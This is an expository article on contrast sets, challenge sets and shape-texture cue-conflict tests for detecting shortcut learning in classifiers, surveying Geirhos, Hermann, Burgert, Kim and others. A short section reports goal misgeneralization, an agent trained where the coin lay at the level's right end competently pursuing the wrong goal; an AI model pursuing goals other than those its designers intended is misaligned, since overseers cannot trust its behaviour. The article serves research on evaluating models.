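# Contrast sets, challenge sets and cue-conflict stimuli: tests that separate shortcuts from intended features, and their use in inferring agents' goals

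## Why ordinary test sets cannot tell a shortcut from the intended rule

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from examples. Developers label each example with the correct answer, then run a training procedure that adjusts the network's parameters to minimize its average error on those examples. They then measure accuracy on a test set, a group of examples drawn from the same source in the same way but kept out of training. A high score is the usual evidence that the classifier has learned its task.

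Several rules can give the right answers on data from one source, and designers usually care which of them the classifier has learned. Researchers build contrast sets, challenge sets and cue-conflict stimuli to find out. These tests are made in quite different ways, but each relies on inputs for which the rival rules give different answers.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules that a network might learn by how widely they hold. Some rules fit the training examples but fail on anything new. Others, called *shortcuts*, agree with the correct label on all or nearly all of the training data and also pass an ordinary test set, but fail when the data change in some systematic way. A shortcut works because of a *spurious correlation*, a statistical link between some feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part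 of the task. The *intended feature* is the property of an input that the task's designers want the model's answer to depend on. A *conflict input* is one on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers.

Geirhos and colleagues cite a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. A healthy patient at a hospital with many pneumonia cases would be a conflict input for this classifier.

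### A worked example

Suppose a classifier must label photographs "cow" or "camel". Two features matter, the animal (cow or camel) and the ground (grass or sand). The label always matches the animal, so the animal is the intended feature. Cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, so the two features agree in 95% of photographs. A test set of 1,000 photographs from the same source then has 950 in which the features agree and 50 conflict inputs, which show cows on sand or camels on grass.

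| Rule | Accuracy on the 950 agreeing inputs | Accuracy on the 50 conflict inputs | Accuracy on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the animal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow the ground | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Follow the animal, but misread one in twenty at random | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The last two rules get the same overall score, so a developer who sees only that number cannot tell them apart. One rule depends on the animal and sometimes gets it wrong, while the other would score just as well if the animals were removed from the pictures. Scores between 95% and 100% are also ambiguous. A classifier that scores 97% might follow the animal and err on 3% of both kinds of photograph, or it might be right on all 950 agreeing photographs and only 20 of the other 50, which is worse than chance on those 50.

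A developer who suspects that the ground is the shortcut can score the 50 conflict photographs separately, but only if someone has thought to record the ground in each photograph. Even then, 50 photographs give only a rough estimate. If the true accuracy on such inputs is 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. These limits are a reason to create conflict inputs in large numbers.

Training minimizes mistakes, so one might expect it to favor the animal rule, which makes none on the training photographs, over the ground rule, which makes mistakes on 5% of them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined that expectation in a setting simple enough to analyze, in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each input is a list of 300 numbers. The first is the shortcut, which matches the label (+1 or −1) in 90% of cases and which they multiplied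 by 10 to mimic a feature that a network picks up early. The second is the label itself, a perfect intended feature. The other 298 are random noise. They trained a linear model, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers and predicts the label from the sum's sign, on 1,000 such inputs.

The model reached 100% accuracy on the training data. On fresh inputs, it was about 90% accurate where the shortcut and the label agreed, and about 30% accurate where they conflicted. A test set with the same mix of these two kinds of input as the original data would give an overall accuracy of roughly 84%. From that score alone, the model would look mediocre, and its reliance on the shortcut would not be visible.

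How can a model that leans on the shortcut classify every training example correctly, including the hundred or so conflict inputs among them? It memorizes them. Call the weight on the shortcut *a* and the weight on the intended feature *b*. The model's margin on an input is its output multiplied by the correct label, so a positive margin means a right answer. On a conflict input the margin is

*b* − 10*a* + a contribution from the noise.

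Training of this kind moves toward the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Because the shortcut is ten times larger, a small weight on it has the same effect as a much bigger weight on the intended feature, and 10*a* can end up greater than *b*. The first two terms then add up to a negative number, and the noise has to make up the difference. This is possible in training because including an example's own noise pattern in the weights raises that example's margin in proportion to the number of noise dimensions, while the margins of the other examples shift only by about the square root of that number. A new conflict input has different noise, so the memorized correction does not apply and the model gets it wrong more often than not.

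Puli and colleagues prove that this outcome is very likely when there are few enough conflict inputs and both the shortcut's scale and the number of noise dimensions are large enough. They assume the shortcut's scale, and a model might well favor the intended feature over a fainter shortcut. But they report the same dependence on the shortcut in neural networks, so evidently a model can rely on a shortcut even when the intended feature perfectly predicts the label.

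### When the two features always agree

If the agreement rises from 95% to 100%, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so neither the training set nor the test set contains any conflict inputs. Both rules score 100% on both sets, and a million more photographs from the same source would leave them tied. Which rule the classifier learns then depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions that come with its architecture and training procedure.

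Geirhos and colleagues give a small demonstration. They trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons, in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit such data: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new images of the same kind. When the researchers broke the link between location and class, its accuracy fell to chance. The network had no way of inferring from its training data that people wanted it to use shape. (A convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have taken this particular shortcut.)

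In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on data in which several cues predicted the label equally well, and recorded which cue the networks adopted. In one experiment, color, shape, scale and orientation each predicted the training label perfectly, and only the test images combined them in other ways. Three different architectures all preferred color. In two of them, color determined nearly every answer, so their accuracy on any other cue was 33.3%, the chance level for three classes. Ten runs from different random starting points gave much the same ranking. On photographs of faces, the networks preferred ethnicity to gender and age.

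Scimeca and colleagues' explanation is that cues with short descriptions correspond to far more parameter settings than complicated cues do, so training arrives at them more often. Even if that explanation is incomplete, when several cues predict the labels equally well, the one a model learns is clearly not random, and there is no reason to expect it to be the feature the designers intended.

### The same question about agents

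An agent takes a series of actions in an environment, where each action can affect what it observes next. Its policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward, a number that the designers attach to what happens in the environment. An agent's behavior in training can fit more than one goal, for the same reason that a classifier's can fit more than one rule. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both cases in one framework. Training selects a function from inputs to outputs (labels for a classifier, actions for an agent), and two functions can do equally well in training but differ afterwards. For example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in a video game whose coin always lay at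 the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" fitted its training equally well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates this from capability misgeneralization, in which the policy acts incompetently. Shah and colleagues define a goal as a task that the behavior can be viewed as performing well, whether or not anything inside the agent represents it, and several goals may fit the same behavior at once.

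### Minimal pairs and Winograd schemas

The method of changing one thing while holding the rest fixed is much older than machine learning. Linguists call two words a minimal pair if they differ in a single sound and in meaning, as "pat" and "bat" do. Since nothing else differs, the difference in meaning must come from that sound, so English must treat *p* and *b* as distinct. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) places its method in this tradition and cites work by the linguist Kenneth Pike from 1946.

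The best-known example in computing comes from Terry Winograd's doctoral work on language understanding in the early 1970s: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators instead of the councilmen. *A Collection of Winograd Schemas* reports Winograd's point that a translator into French would need to know which group "they" refers to, because the French pronoun has a gender.

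Hector Levesque proposed turning such pairs into a test of machine understanding around 2010, and he, Davis and Morgenstern explained the reasoning in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. In one schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it's too big" or, in the other version, "too small", and the program must say what "it" refers to. The examiner picks one version of each pair at random. A program that always chooses the nearest noun will be right on one version and wrong on the other, so it averages 50%, as does a program that uses only other cues outside the changed word.

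The changed word can still give away the answer. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", replacing "pregnant" with "carcinogenic" changes what "they" refers to, but a program can resolve both versions just by knowing which adjective goes with which noun. Levesque and colleagues excluded such schemas and expected the rest to require thinking.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report that no system did much better than chance at a competition in 2016. Between May and November 2019, accuracy on the standard set of 273 sentences rose from 72.5% to 90.1%, thanks to language models that had first trained on large amounts of text. Kocijan and his coauthors, who include two of Levesque's original collaborators, conclude that solving Winograd schemas does not demonstrate commonsense reasoning. Douglas Hofstadter had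 predicted this in an email to Davis in 2011. Geirhos and colleagues add that the schemas contained more shortcuts than their designers had envisioned.

### What failing and passing show

Failure on a conflict test can show that a model does not follow the intended rule. If a classifier is right on nearly all photographs where animal and ground agree, and wrong on most of those where they conflict, then it does not follow the animal rule, provided that the conflict photographs are otherwise ordinary. The agreeing photographs are needed for comparison because a classifier that does badly on both kinds may just be a bad classifier. Failure does not always identify the rule that the model does follow. In the face experiment of Scimeca and colleagues, networks were right on 100% of the images where the cues agreed, and neither ethnicity, gender nor age could fully account for this accuracy. The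 researchers suspected that another, unlabeled cue was involved.

Passing such a test proves much less than failing it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) uses images such as one with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. A network that answers "cat" to that image has not followed texture on it, but may still have followed something other than shape. Gardner and colleagues make the general point that contrast sets, their small edits of test items, have only negative predictive power. Contrast sets can reveal that a model departs from the correct rule but cannot confirm that it follows the rule, because nobody can label every input in the neighborhood of a test item. Gardner and colleagues note that challenge sets and ordinary test sets have the same limitation.

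*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows that a test that finds no shortcut can mislead researchers about a dataset. The task was to decide whether the first sentence in a pair entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A classifier that saw only the second sentence, which should reveal little about the answer, still scored 70.1%, so it must have been using shortcuts. Other researchers had been treating the examples that such a classifier gets wrong as the "hard" ones. When Feng and colleagues also gave the classifier the last noun of the first sentence, it solved 15% of these "hard" examples. For instance, given "camera" and a sentence about a crying boy, it correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling.

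Passing a test is still useful because it eliminates the rule being tested. A classifier that has passed tests for color, location and size has fewer rival explanations left, but the list of rivals has no natural end. Feng and colleagues observe that anyone who could write down every necessary test would already have a set of rules that solves the task, and would not need to train a model.

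## How shape-texture conflict images are built and scored

In an ordinary photograph of an elephant, the outline and the wrinkled gray skin both indicate an elephant, so a classifier could be using either one. Before 2018, the common view was that convolutional networks recognize objects by shape, combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects. But networks could still classify images after researchers had scrambled the objects' shapes, and they did badly on sketches, which have shapes but little texture.

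Geirhos and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network, and ImageNet is a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.) They used cue-conflict images, which combine cues for different classes, in this case the shape of one class and the texture of another.

### Making the images

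The researchers started with 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle, car and clock. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. For animals, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. For man-made objects, they used pictures of many copies of the object side by side. They defined texture as a region whose statistics are about the same throughout, and shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline.

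Four networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) had to classify all 208 of these images correctly, and the researchers replaced any image that one of them got wrong. This check is needed because if a network cannot recognize elephant skin on its own, its failure to answer "elephant" when the skin covers a cat is no evidence of which cue it favors.

They then merged pairs of images by style transfer, which uses a network that already recognizes images. The network's activations on the object photograph record roughly what is where. The method keeps only how strongly each pair of the network's filters tends to respond together across the whole texture image, which discards information about position. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image until they approximately reproduce both the activations from the object photograph and the correlations from the texture image.

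For example, ResNet-50 gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71.1% on a photograph of a cat and "Indian elephant" 81.4% on a patch of elephant skin. On a hybrid of the two images, it gave "Indian elephant" 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three predictions.

The 160 objects and 48 textures could make 7,680 hybrids, too many for one person to view in a session. The researchers made five for each of the 256 combinations of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. Eighty of these had no conflict because their shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture. The researchers excluded them from the analysis, leaving 1,200.

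### Collecting the answers

Ten people viewed the hybrids. Each image appeared for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise that limited further processing in the brain and made the comparison with the networks fairer. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were asked to choose the category they saw and to guess if unsure, and were told there was "no right or wrong answer". The instructions did not mention shape or texture, because the aim was to find out which cue people use without being told.

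The networks choose from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which are much narrower than the 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues converted the networks' answers with WordNet, a database that records which concepts are kinds of which others, so that "tabby cat" counts as "cat". Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) used the same hybrids in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They describe one way to convert the answers, which is to add up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category and choose the category with the highest total.

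### The shape-bias score

An answer can match the shape's category, the texture's category or neither. Shape bias is the number of shape answers as a share of the answers that match one of the two:

shape bias = *N*(shape) / (*N*(shape) + *N*(texture))

The formula discards every answer that matches neither cue, and there can be many. A ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained gave the shape's category on 11.7% of the images and the texture's category on 48.4%. Its shape bias is therefore 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%, and the remaining 39.9% of its answers do not count. A program that guessed at random among the 16 categories would have a shape bias of about 50%, with seven-eighths of its answers discarded. It therefore helps to report the two match rates alongside the ratio. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the ratio because it does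 not show how well a model recognizes either cue.

Researchers also differ in how they combine results across categories. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median of each category's shape bias, which can differ from the shape bias calculated over all images. The choice could matter, because *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that the balance between shape and texture answers varies considerably across kinds of object.

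In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Results were similar for a much deeper network, a very wide one, a very compact one and one trained on a different collection of photographs, so the finding did not depend on one architecture or on ImageNet alone.

The networks' texture bias depended somewhat on how Geirhos and colleagues made the images. In a control experiment, they cut object silhouettes out of texture images. People still went by shape, but the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. The researchers thought these images were harder to interpret because they separate shape from texture less cleanly.

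### Why silhouettes and edge drawings were not enough

A simpler way to test whether a network needs texture is to remove it, which Geirhos and colleagues tried first. They made silhouettes by filling in the 160 objects in black, and line drawings by running an edge detector over the photographs. The networks recognized far fewer of the silhouettes than people did, and the gap was larger for the drawings. There was no such gap for gray versions of the photographs, which keep both shape and texture.

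These results fit the texture explanation, but they also fit the fact that the networks had trained only on photographs. Networks tend to perform badly after any large change in the statistics of their input, so a network that relied entirely on shape might still fail on a line drawing because its training data contained none.

The hybrids have statistics closer to those of natural images, and they also make a network's mistakes more informative. If the network were only confused by an unfamiliar kind of picture, we would not expect its mistakes to concentrate in the texture's category. ResNet-50 chose that category more than three times as often as the shape's.

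### Stylized-ImageNet

To find out whether the texture bias came from the architecture or the training data, the researchers made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A picture of a lemur keeps its main contours but takes on the painting's brushwork and colors, so the local texture no longer helps to predict the label. The researchers used a different style-transfer method from the one used for the test images, so that a network could not do well on the test just by getting used to one method.

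After training on this data, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. The architecture was the same, so it does not prevent a network from classifying images by shape.

This interpretation assumes that stylization removes the useful texture. To check this, the researchers used BagNets, modified versions of ResNet-50 that process only small patches of an image and cannot relate distant patches to each other. The table gives the share of test images for which the correct class was among a network's five highest-ranked answers, when the network was trained and tested on the same kind of image.

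| Network | Largest patch it can use | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No such limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels still does fairly well on ordinary ImageNet, which helps explain why training on ImageNet does not force a network to learn shapes. Such a network nearly always fails on the stylized version, so local texture alone is no longer enough, although BagNet-33's 48.9% suggests that medium-sized patches still contain a good deal of information.

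Features learned from stylized images also transferred better than features learned from photographs. The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet by the same measure, while the one trained on ImageNet reached only 16.4% on the stylized images.

Geirhos and colleagues also found that a network trained on both datasets and then again on ImageNet was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the standard one (76.7% against 76.1%, counting only its first answer) and better at locating objects in scenes. The evidence is mixed for their claim that the shape-based representation made networks more robust to image distortions. On a benchmark of 15 types of image corruption, training on both datasets reduced the error score from 76.7 to 69.3. But training on stylized images alone, which produced the 81% shape bias, gave a score of 77.3, no better than the standard network's,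 so some of the gain may come from seeing more varied images.

### Where the bias comes from

To investigate the cause further, Hermann and colleagues first trained networks on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. One set consisted of large letters made of small copies of another letter, which psychologists have used since the 1970s to study how people perceive wholes and parts. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. So texture is not inherently easier than shape for these networks to learn, and the researchers next examined what happens during training on ImageNet.

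Random cropping, a routine step in training, was one cause of the networks' bias toward texture. To get more variety from the same photographs, developers usually train networks on randomly chosen rectangles, which may cover as little as 8% of the picture. A small rectangle from a photograph of a dog may contain plenty of fur but little of the dog's outline. When the researchers used a fixed central crop instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and also rose in the three other architectures they tried.

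Other ways of altering the training images had the opposite effect. Random color distortion raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 25.8%, blur to 25.2% and noise to 30.7%. These effects added up, and combining all three with larger minimum crops, stronger alterations and longer training raised the figure to 62.2% without any stylized images. This was a real change in how the network classified the hybrids. Its shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of the total and its texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%, so the share of discarded answers hardly changed.

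The training objective, meaning the task that training rewards a network for doing well, had a smaller effect. Hermann and colleagues compared ordinary training on labels with several objectives that need no labels:

- ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.9% after training on labels.
- When the task was to tell how far an image had been rotated, the figure was 32.3%. But the shape answers had barely increased (from 13.5% to 14.2%), and the rise came almost entirely from fewer texture answers.
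- An objective that makes a network treat altered copies of one image as similar gave only 14.4% in one version and 37.0% in another, called SimCLR.

SimCLR's color distortion and blurring, rather than its objective, probably explain most of the difference in its score, because a network trained on labels with the same image alterations scored 40.4%. Replacing convolution with attention, which weights parts of the image by their content and position, also made little difference (20.2% against 23.2%). Hermann and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the training data matter most. They also found that texture-biased networks still encode a good deal of information about shape.

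The network that reached 62.2% shape bias was less accurate on ImageNet photographs than the standard one (71.1% versus 76.6%). Texture is sometimes the better cue, for instance when telling apart dog breeds with similar shapes. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compared a standard network with a version whose filters span wider areas, a change meant to favor shape. The shape-biased version was 3.1 percentage points more accurate on sketches and 26.5 points less accurate on dog breeds. Calling texture a shortcut therefore assumes that the designers intended the network to use shape, and for some tasks they should not intend that.

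### Newer vision models

The 2018 and 2019 scores come from networks that are now mostly of historical interest. More recent work suggests that texture bias is still common in networks trained only to assign labels, and weaker in many others. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* reports that models trained to generate images favour shape much more than traditional convolutional networks do. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision networks mostly followed texture on a new set of conflict images, and that adding language guidance during training shifted them markedly towards shape.

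Kim and colleagues tested six large vision models on the original hybrids. Three were OpenCLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and three were DINOv2 models, which learn from images without labels. They trained a simple classifier on each model's output and tested whether its preference between shape and texture differed from an even split. All three DINOv2 models significantly preferred shape, but only one of the OpenCLIP models did. On a new set of images, which they designed to make both cues easier to recognize, all six models preferred shape. On both sets, the models lacked the strong preference for texture seen in the older networks.

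### Vision-language models and the effect of prompts

A vision-language model connects an image-processing network, its vision encoder, to a language model, so that users can ask it questions about pictures. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the hybrids to a wide range of these models. In one version of the test, they asked "Which option best describes the image?" and listed the 16 categories. In another, they asked for a short description and matched it to the closest category. The table gives some of their results.

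| Model | Shape bias, multiple choice | Answers matching either cue, multiple choice | Shape bias, description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 47.9% | 69.8% | 53.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 56.0% | 73.8% | 66.2% |
| Qwen-VL Max | 62.4% | 85.5% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1% | 82.3% | 63.2% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Most of the models chose shape more often than texture, though none came close to the human figure. GPT-4V was an outlier, and it also refused to answer about a tenth of the multiple-choice questions. The formula ignores refusals and any other answer that matches neither cue. Larger language models did not have a consistently higher shape bias.

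Much of the shift towards shape in vision-language models was already present in their vision encoders, so language can't account for all of it. CLIP, a common choice of encoder, has a shape bias of about 60% by itself. Gavrikov and colleagues compared eleven vision-language models with their own encoders and found that shape bias differed significantly in only four. In two of those four, the full model had a lower shape bias than its encoder.

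All these models date from early 2024 or before, and their successors may score differently. *BareBones* (2026) tests how well vision-language models understand shape by removing all color and texture from the images. Because the images contain no texture from a second category to compete with the shape, the test does not produce a shape-bias score.

Prompts can shift a model's shape bias, within limits. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify the "primary shape" or the "primary texture" in each hybrid. Compared with the neutral question, asking for the shape often made little difference, while asking for the texture had a larger effect. They then had a language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the scores of earlier prompts as feedback. Prompts alone could move shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, and for InternVL-Chat 1.1 the two extremes were 23.3 points apart.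 The share of answers that matched either cue changed little, so failures to answer don't explain the shifts. The prompt search used the same images as the test, so the range may be narrower on new images.

Instructions also only partly change people's answers. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore texture, their answers were almost the same as under the neutral instruction. When told to ignore shape, participants still had a shape bias of roughly 70%. Hermann and colleagues calculate that these participants named the texture correctly on only 14.2% of the images, where guessing would give 6.25%. Many of them may therefore have fallen back on shape because they could not identify the texture, rather than because they found shape hard to ignore.

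## Whether a conflict score shows preference or reliance

Shape bias is a ratio, so very different models can have the same score. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that names the shape's category on 8% of the hybrids and the texture's category on 2%. Its shape bias is 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%. A model that names the shape's category on 80% of the hybrids and the texture's category on the other 20% has the same shape bias, although it names one of the two categories on every hybrid and the first model does so on only 10%.

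Preference, reliance and cue sensitivity are different quantities. Shape bias measures *preference*, which is the cue a model follows when two cues disagree. *Reliance* is how much a model's performance falls when a cue is missing or uninformative. *Cue sensitivity* is how well a model recognizes the class that one cue signals, measured apart from the other cue. Someone who can recognize a friend equally well by face or by voice is sensitive to both cues and relies on neither, because either is enough on its own. They might still strongly prefer one cue if a video combined the friend's face with a stranger's voice.

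A network can also have a higher shape bias than another but be less sensitive to shape. Kim and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one that had gone through adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. The adversarially trained network had a shape bias of 74%, against 22% for the standard one. But when they showed both networks shapes alone, the adversarially trained one had a sensitivity score of only 0.43 (on a scale from 0 to 1), against 0.56. A developer who saw only the shape bias might conclude that the training had made the network better at recognizing shapes, when it had become worse.

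### Objections to the hybrid images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that a network may follow a cue when cues conflict because that cue is conspicuous, even if the network doesn't rely on it in ordinary photographs. They also raise three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues made the hybrids and collected people's answers.

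The texture cue contains more than texture, because style transfer also copies color and pieces of contour. A boat with the texture of chairs therefore contains fragments of chairs. Kim and colleagues found some support for this by comparing networks' accuracy on each category across different kinds of image. Accuracy on the texture cue was correlated with accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings, which would not be expected if the cue contained no shape. Accuracy on the shape cue mostly tracked accuracy on edge drawings and not on silhouettes, so the hybrid images seem to preserve local contours better than overall form.

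Burgert and colleagues also point out that the texture covers the whole image, including the background, while the object's shape covers only part of it. A network that pools evidence from every position therefore gets more of the texture cue. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues tested this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) by removing the texture from the background. Shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks, by about as much as it rises after training on stylized images. Removing the background texture also makes the outline easier to see, so the extra texture may not explain the whole increase. Still, the networks had not changed, so a good part of the original score must depend on how the researchers composed the images.

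The remaining objection is that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape when they were unsure. This could have inflated the human score but not the networks' texture bias. Burgert and colleagues used written category names instead, but their experiment had no conflict images, so we don't know how much the icons contributed to the original 95.9%.

### Removing one cue at a time

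To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories and altered them in four ways. They cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, which disrupts the object's global shape. They also shuffled a 6 × 6 grid, which disrupts its local shape as well, meaning the contours of its parts. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves strong edges. To remove color, they converted the photographs to grayscale.

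Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each, and no one saw two versions of the same photograph. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
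| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3, a compact convolutional network | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when the researchers reduced texture, but only 28% when they disrupted local shape. If it had classified photographs mainly by texture, shuffling the tiles should have lowered its accuracy only slightly, since each tile keeps its texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. They suggest that the original experiment may have detected this reliance on local shape because its texture cue contained pieces of contour.

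People nearly always follow shape when it conflicts with texture, but this preference does not mean that they need an object's overall outline to recognize it. They kept 96.5% of their accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle, so they hardly relied on global shape to recognize these photographs.

Reliance also depends on what a network has learned to classify. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on five medical datasets and five sets of aerial or satellite images. Removing color substantially lowered accuracy on every medical dataset except a set of chest X-rays, which are already gray. Reducing texture moderately lowered accuracy on images of tissue and blood cells but had little effect on images of retinas and skin. It lowered accuracy on all five sets of aerial or satellite images, and removing color hurt accuracy there too. Shuffling mattered less in both fields than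 it did for everyday photographs. This makes sense for classes such as farmland and residential areas, which have characteristic patterns but no typical outline. The architecture was the same throughout, so these differences must come from the data and the task.

### How far to trust the suppression test

Removing a cue has its own problems, and some of them affect the comparison between texture and local shape.

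Most importantly, the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that a bilateral filter like the one in the experiment leaves about 52% of the texture, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape. The standard ResNet-50 might have lost much more accuracy if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape. However, the shape measurement compares edges at the same positions before and after, so it counts a contour as lost even if its tile has only moved. There is no common scale for matching the strength of the two alterations.

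Shuffling also changes the image's statistics by adding straight edges between the tiles. Burgert and colleagues tested their effect by drawing grid lines over intact photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the lines alone and 0.07 with shuffled tiles. The lines therefore lowered its score a lot even with the object intact, but shuffling lowered it much more. ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.91 with the lines and 0.35 with shuffled tiles, so the lines barely affected it. Older networks may look especially reliant on local shape partly because unfamiliar edges disrupt them. Modern training often erases or replaces parts of images, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this could make networks more tolerant of shuffling without changing which features they use.

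The choice of photographs also affects the result. Most were chosen because a ResNet-50 had classified them with the greatest confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, networks retained an average of 62% of their original accuracy when texture was reduced and 24% when local shape was disrupted. Reducing texture therefore removed 38% of the original accuracy, compared with about 20% on the selected photographs. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes, though it mattered unusually little for some, including corn, zebras and stone walls.

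The comparison with people also depends on how the networks' answers are scored. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When Burgert and colleagues instead took the most probable category, the standard ResNet-50's figure for disrupted local shape rose from 28% to 36%. ConvNeXtV2's rose from 65% to 75%, almost the same as the human figure.

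It seems safe to conclude that the standard ResNet-50 depends heavily on how small parts of an image fit together, and so does not classify by texture alone. It is less certain that the model relies more on local shape than on texture, because the test removed much more local shape than texture.

### Measuring each cue separately

Kim and colleagues tried to fix the conflict test by building a new benchmark, REFINED-BIAS. Besides the leakage between cues, they were concerned that some cues in the hybrids are hard to recognize. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each hybrid they saw. People got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Their agreement on the texture was 0.29 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If someone can't tell what the texture is, their choice of shape is weak evidence of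 which cue they prefer. Geirhos and colleagues had checked that networks could recognize the source images, but a cue can become unrecognizable when style transfer merges it with another.

Kim and colleagues also object to limiting the answers to 16 categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, the usual scoring records "cat", because rabbits are not among the 16 categories. When Kim and colleagues allowed all the network's classes, convolutional networks on average named the shape on 4% of the hybrids and the texture on 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. The restriction is well justified for comparing networks with people, though, because people also had to choose from 16 options.

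REFINED-BIAS has 6,000 images in 20 categories, and each image contains only one cue. Ten categories have distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and appear as white contours on black. The other ten have distinctive textures, such as strawberries, and appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. A network ranks all its classes from most to least likely. If *r* is the rank it gives to the correct class, then:

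shape sensitivity = the average of 1/*r* over the shape images

texture sensitivity = the average of 1/*r* over the texture images

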